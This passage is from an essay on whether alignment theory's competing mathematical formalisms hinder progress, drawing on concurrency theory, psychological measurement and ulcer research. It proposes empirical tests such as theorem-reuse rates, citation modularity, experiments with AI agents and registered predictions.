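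These starting points lead to different answers about when two processes are the same. Suppose two drinks machines each take a coin, wait for the customer to press their only button, and then pour either tea or coffee. One machine selects the drink when the coin goes in, and the other when the customer presses the button. Both can accept and refuse the same actions at every stage, so they are the same process in CSP's standard theory. They differ in CCS because, after the coin goes in, only the second machine can still pour either drink.

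Petri nets also distinguish a process that performs two tasks independently from one that performs them one after the other in either order. The two processes are equivalent in the basic theories of CSP and CCS, because an observer who records one event at a time sees the same two sequences. In a Petri net, the first process's tasks use separate tokens, while the second's both need the same token. If each task takes a minute, the first process can finish in one minute and the second needs two.

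The formalisms disagree about whether two processes are the same, but most of the disagreement disappears once someone specifies the purpose of the comparison. An engineer checking whether a system can get stuck doesn't need to know when the drinks machine's choice was fixed, while one working out how fast it runs does need to know which steps are independent.

Concurrency theorists worked out many of these relations in detail. In 1990 Rob van Glabbeek ordered about a dozen definitions of sameness by the distinctions each one draws. Nielsen and Sassone's *Petri Nets and Other Models of Concurrency* collects results that use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to relate Petri nets to several other models. One of these is the event structure, a set of events and a record of which events cause or exclude which others. Tracing every way the tokens in a net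 can move produces an event structure. Winskel's *Relations in Concurrency* gives a single notion, the profunctor, a central role in relating the models. Profunctors generalise ordinary relations. Milner showed how to translate programs in the lambda calculus, a small notation for computing with functions, into pi-calculus processes.

A concurrency theorist can therefore often find out what a translation between formalisms preserves and loses. Turning a Petri net into a list of possible sequences, for instance, is known to discard which events are independent. Alignment theorists have such results for only a few pairs of formalisms, mainly natural latents with condensation and causal graphs with factored space models. But the classifications did not lead concurrency theorists to agree on one formalism or on what a process is.

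Abramsky (2006) titled his paper *What are the fundamental structures of concurrency? We still don't know!* He thought new process calculi were too easy to invent, and called the result the "next 700 process algebras" syndrome. He repeated a comparison attributed to the mathematician André Weil, for whom finding the right definitions in number theory was like carving hard rock, while defining a type of space he had invented was like sculpting with snow. Abramsky thought concurrency theorists were working with snow, because nothing outside their subject could show that a definition was bad in the way that the whole numbers or a physical experiment could.

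Abramsky also thought concurrency theory lacked anything like Church's thesis. In the 1930s, several independent definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent, which persuaded mathematicians that they had found the right concept. Concurrency theorists had some results about which calculi can express what, but no compelling account of when a calculus can express everything it should. They had defined "process" and "information flow" only within particular calculi, of which there were many. Abramsky thought Petri nets and event structures came closest to a definition that did not depend on the notation.

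Abramsky had once felt sure that having so many formalisms was a scandal, but he no longer did. He judged such theories by the tools they provided, which he compared to the differential equations and Fourier transforms of physics. The tools included diagrams of states joined by labelled steps, bisimulation (a method for checking that two processes can match each other step by step), and ways of using automata to check that a system meets its specification. Researchers had thoroughly absorbed these tools and applied them to security, biology and quantum computing. The drawback, he thought, was that this success also made variants easy to produce.

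In the mid-1990s Gavin Lowe used checking software for CSP to discover an attack on a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978 for proving identity over a network. He could do this without an agreed theory of concurrency because enough people had developed CSP for someone to build software on it.

This is encouraging for people who want several formalisms, but less so for programs of two or three people. By 1996 concurrency theorists were holding their seventh international conference, and a community that large could sustain several traditions, each with its own textbooks and software. They also had no deadline for the fundamental theory. Most importantly, the systems they studied already existed, so when Lowe's software found an attack, anyone could check it against the protocol. Nobody can check a theorem about superintelligent agents this way, because no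 such agents exist yet.

Abramsky's complaint that the concepts of computer science are too pliable applies at least as strongly to alignment theory. He expected little help from biology, whose basic concepts seemed to him even more pliable. He had more hope for physics, where people studying quantum information had begun to need their own account of processes. Trained neural networks may come closest to giving alignment theorists a fixed subject matter, because they behave the same way whatever definitions a theorist prefers. Kirchner's condensation scores on small language models and Wentworth's tests of natural abstractions in an image generator are early attempts to use networks this way.

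### Measures in psychology

Psychologists use questionnaires and tasks, called measures, to estimate constructs that they can't observe directly, such as self-esteem or job satisfaction. These measures have multiplied for decades without being reconciled, even though psychologists have plenty of data. Measures are not formalisms, but they too determine which results can be combined.

*Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) used two American Psychological Association databases, one of tests and one of the studies that use them. Most measures appeared in only one or two studies. Only seven had more than 10,000 recorded uses. Six of those assess depression, anxiety or psychosis, and the other assesses self-esteem. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use someone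 else's.

Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (*A Fragmented Field*, 2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering about 30 years. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, use most measures only a few times and show no sign of moving towards a standard.

The online supplement to *A fragmented field* expresses how widely use is spread as an effective number of measures,

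D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all recorded uses that went to measure i. If psychologists used two measures equally often, D would be 2. If one had 90% of the uses and the other 10%, D would be about 1.4. For psychology as a whole, D is 1,626, which means that use is as spread out as it would be among 1,626 equally popular measures. The figure is 919 for personality and social psychology, 671 for the psychology of work, 499 for health and clinical psychology, 429 for educational and developmental psychology, and 132 for cognitive psychology.

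Whether the fragmentation is getting worse depends partly on how one counts. Elson and colleagues first reported that it was increasing, but *Author Correction* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2024) fixed an error in the calculation and changed the conclusion to "remains fairly consistently fragmented". Anvari and colleagues report a trend towards greater fragmentation. The corrected result and Anvari's could both be right, because the corrected score compares the spread of use with the widest spread possible for that number of measures. A field that uses 100 measures equally often scores 100%. If it adds another 100 and uses all 200 equally often, it still scores 100%, although its effective number of measures has doubled.

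Alignment theorists will recognise how the harm comes about. Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale", so two studies that name the same measure may have used different ones. Other measures have different names but quantify the same thing. Researchers also drop or reword questions without saying so. Anyone combining the results then can't tell whether two studies found different things about people or only used different instruments.

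Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Read my lips*, explain how a redundant construct can look new. Random error in two measures makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between what they measure. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

If two questionnaires measure exactly the same thing and each has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation between them is 1 × √0.49 = 0.7. A researcher who ignores measurement error could conclude that they measure two related but distinct constructs.

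Researchers also have an incentive to introduce new constructs, since a paper that does so may collect hundreds or thousands of citations. Separate teams can also respond to the same concern at the same time, as when different teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining" around 2000. Bowling and colleagues think that multiplying constructs may help when a topic is new, provided that researchers later compare them and drop the redundant ones. But the number of constructs in the psychology of work has more than doubled since 2013, and Bowling and colleagues call for a temporary moratorium on new ones.

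Other psychologists defend the variety. In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) argue that a measure may need changes for a new language, age group or setting. Measures with the same name may also follow different theories. Researchers conceive of psychopathy in several ways, for example, and need a measure for each. Their best example is general mental ability, for which psychologists have devised a very large number of tests. The results agree so well that the variety is evidence that the tests measure something real. If everyone had used the same test, psychologists could have mistaken a flaw in it for a fact about ability.

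This argument, that independent routes to one conclusion strengthen it, is sound where people have compared the routes, as they have for mental ability. But most measures in psychology appear in only one or two studies, so they can hardly have been compared with many others. The argument therefore describes what variety could do for psychology better than what it usually does.

Even so, the two sides agree on a remedy. Elson and colleagues propose an open repository of measures, which language models could search for overlaps. Iliescu and colleagues support the idea and think the repository most needs a technical standard for describing tests, drawn up by an international group. The repository resembles the index of linked posts that someone proposed for alignment research. *Beyond redundancy*, an article on organisational psychology, gives a reason to doubt that better tools are enough.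 Psychologists have known about the problem for decades, and new constructs keep appearing even in areas with sophisticated methods of measurement. The article suggests that people also disagree about what constructs mean and whom they are for.

Psychology is weak evidence about how fast alignment formalisms will multiply, since six formalisms are far fewer than the thousands of new measures psychologists create each year. It is better evidence about whether experiments would reconcile them. Psychologists can give two questionnaires to the same people and check whether the answers correlate, but they mostly haven't done this enough to reduce the number of measures. Alignment theorists have far fewer experiments, but they have the advantage that a proof of equivalence between two definitions has no measurement error.

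The seven most popular tests also suggest that users can do some of the standardising. Doctors and drug trials need scores they can compare between patients, which may be why clinical scales dominate that list. Clinical psychologists still use many other measures, hence the figure of 499, but the popular ones give them common ground. Alignment theory has hardly any such users. If AI developers began to rely on some theoretical quantity when deciding whether to release a model, they might standardise it faster than theorists could by agreement, even if it wasn't the best one.

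### The cause of stomach ulcers

Ulcer research illustrates the opposite danger, of giving up an approach too early. In the usual account, researchers in the first half of the twentieth century disagreed over whether excess stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. His staining method was unsuitable for the spiral bacteria involved, but researchers believed him and dropped the bacterial hypothesis. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

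Zollman used this account to motivate his model because it seemed to show one widely read result misleading a group of reasonable scientists. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether anyone was still studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers when Palmer published. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of ulcers, and analysed 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among others. In contrast, 145 papers contained "acid" or a word that includes it.

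In a broader search of PubMed, Radomski and colleagues found 2,579 English-language papers on peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, of which 10 also mentioned bacteria. For 1954 to 1964, 13 out of 3,251 did. The share was 0.4% in both periods. Interest in bacteria was already so low before Palmer's study that it did not visibly fall afterward.

The evidence leaves out work in other languages, and software alone had indexed 80 of the 186 search results, so the database may have missed some relevant papers. Citation records from the time are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. But the usual account never had much evidence either. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study attracts critics as well as believers. Two researchers had warned in 1940 that Palmer's type of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper, so it is odd that nobody raised the problem if many people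 were still working on bacteria.

If Palmer did not end the bacterial hypothesis, other things probably weakened it. Early bacteriologists backed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and recommended removing the sources surgically, which was dangerous and impractical. From 1943, surgeons found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. Others blamed stress, especially when cases multiplied among soldiers in the Second World War. The 1940 study did find spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but it was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.

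In the revised history, the field still settled too early. Šešelja and a colleague argued in 2014 that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, since its supporters could have answered each main objection with methods available at the time. The hypothesis might have been saved if someone had distinguished Rosenow's failed version from the general idea and kept looking while a rival approach was relieving patients' symptoms. But it would not have been saved by researchers reading less of each other's work.

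Alignment theory could make the same mistake. A hardness proof for one class of infra-Bayesian problems, or a failed attempt to find natural latents in one network, is evidence against that version but much weaker evidence against the program. Methods that make current models behave well may also draw researchers away from studying the goals of advanced systems, just as a successful operation drew doctors away from the cause of ulcers. Some of those methods may still prove right, since the operation did help patients and acid does play a part in ulcers.

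Ulcer research produced more than 2,500 papers in eleven years, enough to explore many approaches, yet almost everyone avoided the right one. So adding theorists to alignment would not in itself keep unpopular formalisms alive. Ulcer researchers did have time and patients, so a doctor in 1982 could examine a stomach with a better method and correct a decades-old error, though patients had suffered in the meantime. If Adam Shimi is right that people may get only one chance with the first very capable AI systems, a similar mistake in alignment theory might not be discovered until it was too late to correct.

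### Which cases people remember

The well-known historical cases are a biased sample, and a reader can find an argument for either side in them. The definitions of computation from the 1930s and the two versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s are famous as rival formalisms that people later proved equivalent. Milner's search for a lambda calculus of concurrency, which would have given that field a similar foundation, is known mainly to specialists. Failed attempts at unification are easier to forget because they usually produce no theorem to teach or date to remember.

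Suppose 100 young sciences each had several formalisms and 30 of them unified. If historians wrote about 90% of those that did and 20% of the rest, readers would know of 27 that unified and 14 that did not. They would conclude that about two thirds of such sciences unify, when the true figure is 30%. These numbers are invented, but readers would overestimate how often sciences unify whenever historians wrote much more about the ones that did.

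The cases of premature consensus have a similar problem. Besides ulcers, Radomski and colleagues name Mendel's genetics and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift as the most prominent examples of good hypotheses that scientists abandoned or ignored too soon. People know these stories because the hypotheses later won. Correct rejections, such as when doctors stopped blaming bad teeth for ulcers, get little attention. We therefore can't infer from three famous mistakes whether scientists are wrong about one abandoned hypothesis in ten or one in a thousand. And if scientists abandoned a correct hypothesis and never returned to it, nobody would know to count it.

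Radomski and colleagues add that historical examples of their specific concern, too much communication leading a whole field astray, are very hard to find. When scientists drop a good hypothesis, some of them usually object, which causes a controversy. This is only mild evidence against the danger in Zollman's model, because if nobody objected, there would be no controversy for historians to study.

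Counts of whole literatures suffer less from this bias than famous stories do. The psychological databases include measures that everyone forgot, and the search of ulcer papers covered authors whom no history mentions. The ulcer count overturned the story philosophers had been telling. Nobody has made a comparable count of mathematical formalisms, so nobody knows what share of them a field usually keeps, merges or drops. That share can't be worked out from concurrency theory, which may be unusual because a prominent researcher was willing to say in print that its foundations were missing.

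## What evidence could settle the question

There is only one field of alignment theory, so nobody can compare a version that has a common formalism with a version that has several. Comparing the field before and after a change would not show what caused any difference. If theorists adopted a standard in 2027 and were proving twice as many useful theorems by 2030, the cause might be the standard, or better AI assistants and more money. Refine had the same weakness on a small scale, because Shimi had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take part.

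The most important outcome is whether a theory helps to align a powerful AI, but no one can observe that until someone has built one. Even then, a good outcome would not show that having many formalisms had produced it. The available evidence therefore concerns intermediate outcomes, such as whether research programs use each other's results and whether different formalisms solve different problems.

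Kuhn's vocabulary also needs testing. One forum critic doubts that AI safety researchers should rely on Kuhn, partly because his ideas lack clear empirical support apart from the case studies in his book. The critic would reconsider if a study made "paradigm" and "normal science" measurable and used data since the 1960s to support or improve Kuhn's account.

*The network structure of scientific revolutions* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) provides part of this evidence. The study represented each of many subjects as a network of Wikipedia articles connected by hyperlinks, and dated each concept by the earliest year in its article's introduction or history section. It treated a paradigm as a module, a group of concepts with many links to one another and few to the rest. An abrupt paradigm shift should then move many concepts into different modules at once. Instead, the typical subject had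 a short period of little change, a long period of moderate change, a short period of much greater change and then stability. The paper concludes that concepts change gradually, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought, rather than in Kuhn's abrupt breaks.

"Paradigm" can be measured, but this measurement does not favour Kuhn. It is also a poor test of what happens to competing schools, because present-day articles show how editors now connect ideas and probably omit much of what scientists abandoned. A module of linked concepts differs from an achievement that a community takes as its model.

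### Counting what crosses between programs

The most direct measure of accumulation is how often theorists use one another's theorems. A researcher would list the theorems each program has published, then record every earlier alignment result that the proofs in later papers rely on, leaving out results that are only mentioned. The cross-program reuse rate is the share of these results that come from another program.

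The rate needs a baseline, because a program that produces most of the field's theorems will mostly reuse its own. If theorists used results without regard to program, the expected rate would be

1 − Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is program i's share of the field's results and also of its reuse. Suppose one program has 40%, another 20% and four others 10% each. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the expected rate is 76%. An actual rate of 10% would be about an eighth of that.

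Even then, a low rate could mean either that theorists can't use results from elsewhere or that they don't need them because the formalisms are complementary. Whoever does the count should therefore ask each author whether she ever gave up on using a result she wanted from another program. If most did, the critics of variety are right about the harm it does, but if hardly any did, the low rate is not a problem.

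Counting links between researchers is easier than reading their proofs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted co-authorship links in two larger communities, AI safety and AI ethics, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links joined people from the same community. This separation was greater than in two random baselines, one that kept the links but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, and one that rewired the links but kept each author's number of links.

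Roytburg and Miller measured connections between AI safety and AI ethics by co-authorship rather than citation, because co-authors have to engage fully with each other's research, whereas people cite for many reasons. They found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, and that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a single community from 83.1% to 90.7%. For alignment theory, someone could repeat the calculation without Abram Demski, who has ties to several programs. If most links between programs disappeared, that would mean the programs depend on him to stay in touch.

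The method would need changes because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and alignment theorists publish much of their work as forum posts. In a field of a few dozen people, two joint papers could also change the result noticeably. Resolution's agent foundations team may soon write papers with colleagues who study singular learning theory. Those papers would show that people from different programs can work together, but not that one program had used a theorem from another.

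There are few enough translation theorems between formalisms to check by hand whether anyone has used each one to prove a result that was new in the formalism it translates into. By this standard, the March 2026 comparison of natural latents with condensation counts for less than it first seems to, because Wentworth and Lorell had already proved the agreement theorem it derived. A translation that only reproduces known results still confirms that two theories agree. But if incompatible formalisms are keeping useful theorems from being applied elsewhere, new results should appear soon after someone proves a translation.

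Rediscoveries are the hardest of these to count, because people can list only the ones they have noticed. The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake would work here. Two people search separately for pairs of equivalent results. If one finds *a* pairs, the other finds *b*, and *m* pairs appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, if they find six and eight pairs, with four in common, the estimate is 12. They have found 10 different pairs, so they have missed about two. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes that every pair is equally easy to find, and both people would miss the pairs whose notation differs most.

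Specialists in other programs and in machine learning would also help by searching for earlier versions of randomly chosen theorems. If 5% of theorems were rediscoveries, a sample of 50 would contain none about 8% of the time. Finding none in a sample that size would make widespread repetition unlikely but would not rule out occasional cases. The searchers would also have to ask authors what they had known, since knowingly building on similar work is not rediscovery.

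### Reading agreement from citations

Sociologists have tried to detect consensus without asking experts. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, followed a quantity called modularity in the citation networks of contested subjects. It measures how far a network divides into separate groups. For a given division,

Q = Σ (share of links inside the group − (share of link ends in the group)²),

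added up over the groups. Suppose two programs have 100 citation links in all, 45 within each program and 10 between them. Each program has half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. If 25 links were within each program and 50 between them, Q would be 0, which is what random linking would give. Shwed and Bearman read a fall in modularity over time as the formation of consensus.

Researchers found that work on climate change answered questions quickly and moved on to new ones, while work on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to old questions. Work on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were answering scientifically irrelevant criticism from outside.

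Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the method treats a lack of citations as disagreement, and wanted it to distinguish favourable citations from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups, and that sorting citations this way would bring back the expert judgement the method was meant to avoid.

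The objection that citation patterns are a poor measure of agreement is stronger for alignment theory than for smoking research, where scientists were at least asking the same question. Someone who works on singular learning theory may never cite a paper on infra-Bayesianism because she has no use for it. And when Thornley and Wentworth criticise each other's views on shutdown, their citations reduce modularity (the degree to which a citation network divides into separate clusters) even though they disagree. Someone would have to read the citations to see whether they express agreement, which is feasible with only a few hundred.

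Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, adapt the idea to the formation of new fields. They link two papers whenever a third cites both, calculate modularity for each three-year window, and repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the citing papers to see how much it varies. They applied this to three fields:

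- In superstring theory, modularity fell sharply in the mid-1980s, when a result by Green and Schwarz drew particle physicists and gravity theorists to the subject.
- In higher-order network science, which studies interactions among three or more things at once, it fell from 0.820 before 2020 to 0.549 afterwards.
- In graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, it fell from 2016 to 2021 and then rose again.

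A fall in modularity can be misleading. In network science, most of the sharp drop around 2020 depended on a single review article that cited work from many disciplines, and only about 20% of the drop remained without it. A good survey of alignment theory could lower the field's modularity in the same way without anyone proving a translation between formalisms. Nakajima and colleagues add that a review may appear because a field is already coming together, and that AI systems now make articles with long reference lists easier to produce. They suggest counting a link only when several independent papers support it.

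The smallest field Nakajima and colleagues studied had 16,530 citing papers. The 2025 Shallow Review lists 79 outputs across its theory agendas, or about 240 over three years at that rate. With so few outputs, the resampling would probably show that the estimates for alignment theory were very uncertain. Nakajima and colleagues also chose fields that they already knew had come together, and they cite a study in which computational social science became more fragmented between 2000 and 2020. The measure can also respond to changes in publishing. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, which covers two HIV/AIDS journals, reports that modularity generally rose over twenty years but dropped sharply after the journals began labelling articles by discipline.

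A related measure shows whether a field has a canon. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers to rank the 50 most-cited papers in each of 241 subjects every year, then calculated how closely each year's ranking matched the next. The correlation was 0.25 on average when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupted earlier work, meaning roughly that later papers cited them without also citing the work they built on, fell from 49% to 13%.

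Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why a canon can keep new ideas out. Readers with too many papers to consider judge new ones by their relation to famous ones, and new ideas that arrive too quickly compete for attention before any can spread. Their findings support this worry mainly for fields hundreds of times larger than alignment theory. In a supplement, they acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, that small, new fields may explore several directions until they settle on a fruitful canon, which then helps them grow. People who want many formalisms now and fewer later expect this pattern.

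The measure is cheap to compute for alignment theory. If n works are on both years' lists and d is the change in each one's rank, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of five works, Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 0.8. It would be useful to calculate ρ within each program as well as for the whole field. If every program had a stable list but the lists shared no works, the field would have several schools and no common canon.

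### Experiments on a field this small

Counting can describe the field but cannot show the effect of changing it. A modest experiment would be to have outside mathematicians and computer scientists score solutions to a common set of problems. Each program could nominate two problems, stated in ordinary language so that no formalism has an advantage, and anyone could attempt them. The judges would decide whether each proof was valid and whether it solved the problem as stated. The forum critic who doubts Kuhn thinks AI safety researchers largely agree about ends and are confused about means, which, if true, would make such scoring feasible. The shutdown problem would test whether they agree about ends, since Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether lost coins count against an agent.

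Suppose a field had six formalisms and twelve problems, and the best single formalism solved five of the problems while all six together solved nine. The extra four could be due to variety, or to six programs having more people than one. A fair comparison would need a single program with as many people as all six combined, but nobody could assemble one because few theorists would switch formalisms.

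AI agents allow a fairer comparison, because an experimenter can run many copies of the same model and assign each copy a formalism at random. Every agent would get the same problem in plain words and the papers of one formalism. If agents succeed 30% of the time with one formalism and 50% with another, about 93 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To approximate rerunning the field with one formalism or with many, the experimenter could also compare teams of six agents that all use the same formalism with teams in which each agent uses a different one, and let some of the mixed teams exchange results.

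In this experiment, a model might do better with causal graphs than with infra-Bayesian sets just because it has read far more about causal graphs. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so 93 runs would provide more evidence about that model than about the formalism, and the experiment should use several models. The problems would need recent, unpublished solutions, so that agents couldn't remember the answers but researchers could check them. Because the problems would already be solved, the experiment would test how well a formalism helps agents answer clear questions, not whether having many formalisms helps people find better questions.

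Funders could run a different experiment by staggering their grants. A funder that can't afford to support joint work between every pair of programs at once could draw lots to decide which pairs start in 2027 and which in 2029, and compare the two groups before the second group starts. If the rate of theorem reuse rose from 5% to 20% in the funded pairs and from 5% to 12% in the waiting pairs, the funder would attribute eight of the fifteen percentage points to the grants.

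*Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation* shows why the waiting group matters. It examined a program that began funding research on microbes in buildings in 2004. The funded researchers' collaboration network went from many separate groups to fewer than five. The comparison group also consolidated over the same years, but more slowly, and levelled off at 15 to 20 groups. Without that comparison, the evaluators would have credited the program with the whole change. They did not expect the first grants to affect publications until 2006 or 2007, so a two-year wait between groups may be too short.

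An evaluation of a European research hub on climate change and agriculture used a less useful baseline. It compared the researchers' network with random networks, which do not show how the same researchers would have behaved without the hub. The network's modularity fell from 0.85 in 2008–2010 to 0.76 in 2012–2014, and the share of authors in the largest connected group rose from 48% to about 65%. The evaluators thought the overall structure had changed little.

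The greatest obstacle to an experiment in alignment theory is the small number of research programs. If a funder chose three of six programs by lot, there would be only 20 possible draws, so even the most favourable result could arise by luck one time in 20. Randomising the 15 pairs of programs would give more possible draws, but the pairs overlap, and a theorist who learned a second formalism for one pair could use it in another.

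### Predictions that theorists register in advance

Program leaders could also write down what they expect before the evidence comes in, and agree on which results would count against their programs. Neuroscientists have done this on a large scale for two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is found mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central role.

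Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. Before the results were published, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out where the theories disagreed, and which results would count as a pass or a fail for each, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes surgically implanted in patients with epilepsy. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, they chose their analysis methods using a third of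 the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

Integrated information theory correctly predicted that the back of the brain would hold information about what people saw, and that some activity there would last as long as the picture. It also predicted sustained synchrony between areas there, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theory correctly predicted that the prefrontal cortex would distinguish faces from objects. It also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but the planned analysis found this pattern in none of 655 prefrontal electrodes. The same method found such responses elsewhere in the brain, so it was not simply too weak to detect them.

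These results did not end the dispute. Ferrante and colleagues had expected that disagreement over the evidence might persist, so the neutral team and each side wrote separate interpretations. The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, and the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Other theories also make some of the failed predictions, so the test did not neatly separate two rivals. The consortium has released its magnetic and electrical recordings for others to analyse. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next round, which uses monkeys and mice.

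Ferrante and colleagues note that their experiment could test only each theory's proposal about where the brain implements its mathematical or computational core, not the core itself. A theorist can therefore change the proposal and keep the core. This limitation would be worse in alignment theory. Someone who fails to find natural latents in a neural network could likewise blame the choice of variables or the network. To prevent this, Wentworth and Lorell would have to say in advance which networks and variables to use, how large an error they would tolerate, and whether a failure would count against the theory or only against the search method.

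Alignment theorists can also register predictions about mathematics, where a valid proof leaves less room for interpretation than a brain recording. Suppose the leader of one program gives a 70% chance that someone will prove a certain theorem by 2029, the leader of another gives 20%, and nobody proves it. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04. Averaged over a few dozen predictions, such scores would show whose judgement of a formalism's prospects deserves weight, but not whether the theorems will help with alignment.

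Even looking for something to test would be informative. The Cogitate researchers could design their study because the two theories implied different answers to the same question. If Wentworth and Kosoy spent a few days with a neutral researcher and could find no question on which their theories differ, that would be good evidence that the theories are complementary or address separate subjects.

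### What each position predicts

| Measure | Many formalisms are healthy | Many formalisms hold the field back | Shared problems matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of theorems across programs | Low for now, and few theorists want more | Low, and many theorists have tried and failed | Low, but theorists follow one another's solutions |
| Citation between programs | Rare until one program has a major success | Rare until someone provides translations or a standard | Common around agreed problems |
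| Translations that yield new results | Few, because most formalisms answer different questions | Many, soon after people start to look | Some, but they do little to solve agreed problems |
| Unknowing rediscoveries | Rare | Common, especially across different notations | Rare once programs work from one list of problems |
| Common problem set | Different formalisms solve different problems | One formalism solves nearly everything the others do | Outsiders and rivals agree on which solutions work |
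| AI agents in different formalisms | Mixed teams beat uniform teams | Uniform teams beat mixed ones | The statement of the problem matters more than the formalism |
| Staggered funding | Grants for new programs yield results that existing ones missed | Grants for translation yield the most | Grants for solving an agreed problem yield the most |
| Registered predictions | Leaders find real disagreements that are still open | Most disagreements disappear after translation | Leaders agree in advance on what would change their minds |

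The table simplifies each position, and supporters of each should correct the entries before anyone collects data. Even so, some rows are much more useful than others. Suppose someone finds a low rate of theorem reuse but does not investigate why. If this result has a 90% chance under the first position and a 95% chance under the second, it favours the second by only 1.06 to 1. Suppose instead that mixed teams of AI agents clearly beat uniform ones, which has a 70% chance under the first position and a 20% chance under the second. That result favours the first by 3.5 to 1. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a count that both sides already expect is hardly worth collecting.

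Some people could reasonably keep their view whatever the results. Someone who wants many formalisms as insurance expects most of them to look wasteful. If the extra ones matter only in the one case in 20 where the leading approach fails, she would predict a decade in which they produce nothing. A critic who expects very capable AI within three years will care little that variety helps after ten. And AFFINE's organisers, who think the field has not yet stated its core problems properly, could dismiss any score on a set of today's problems, even if outsiders marked it fairly.
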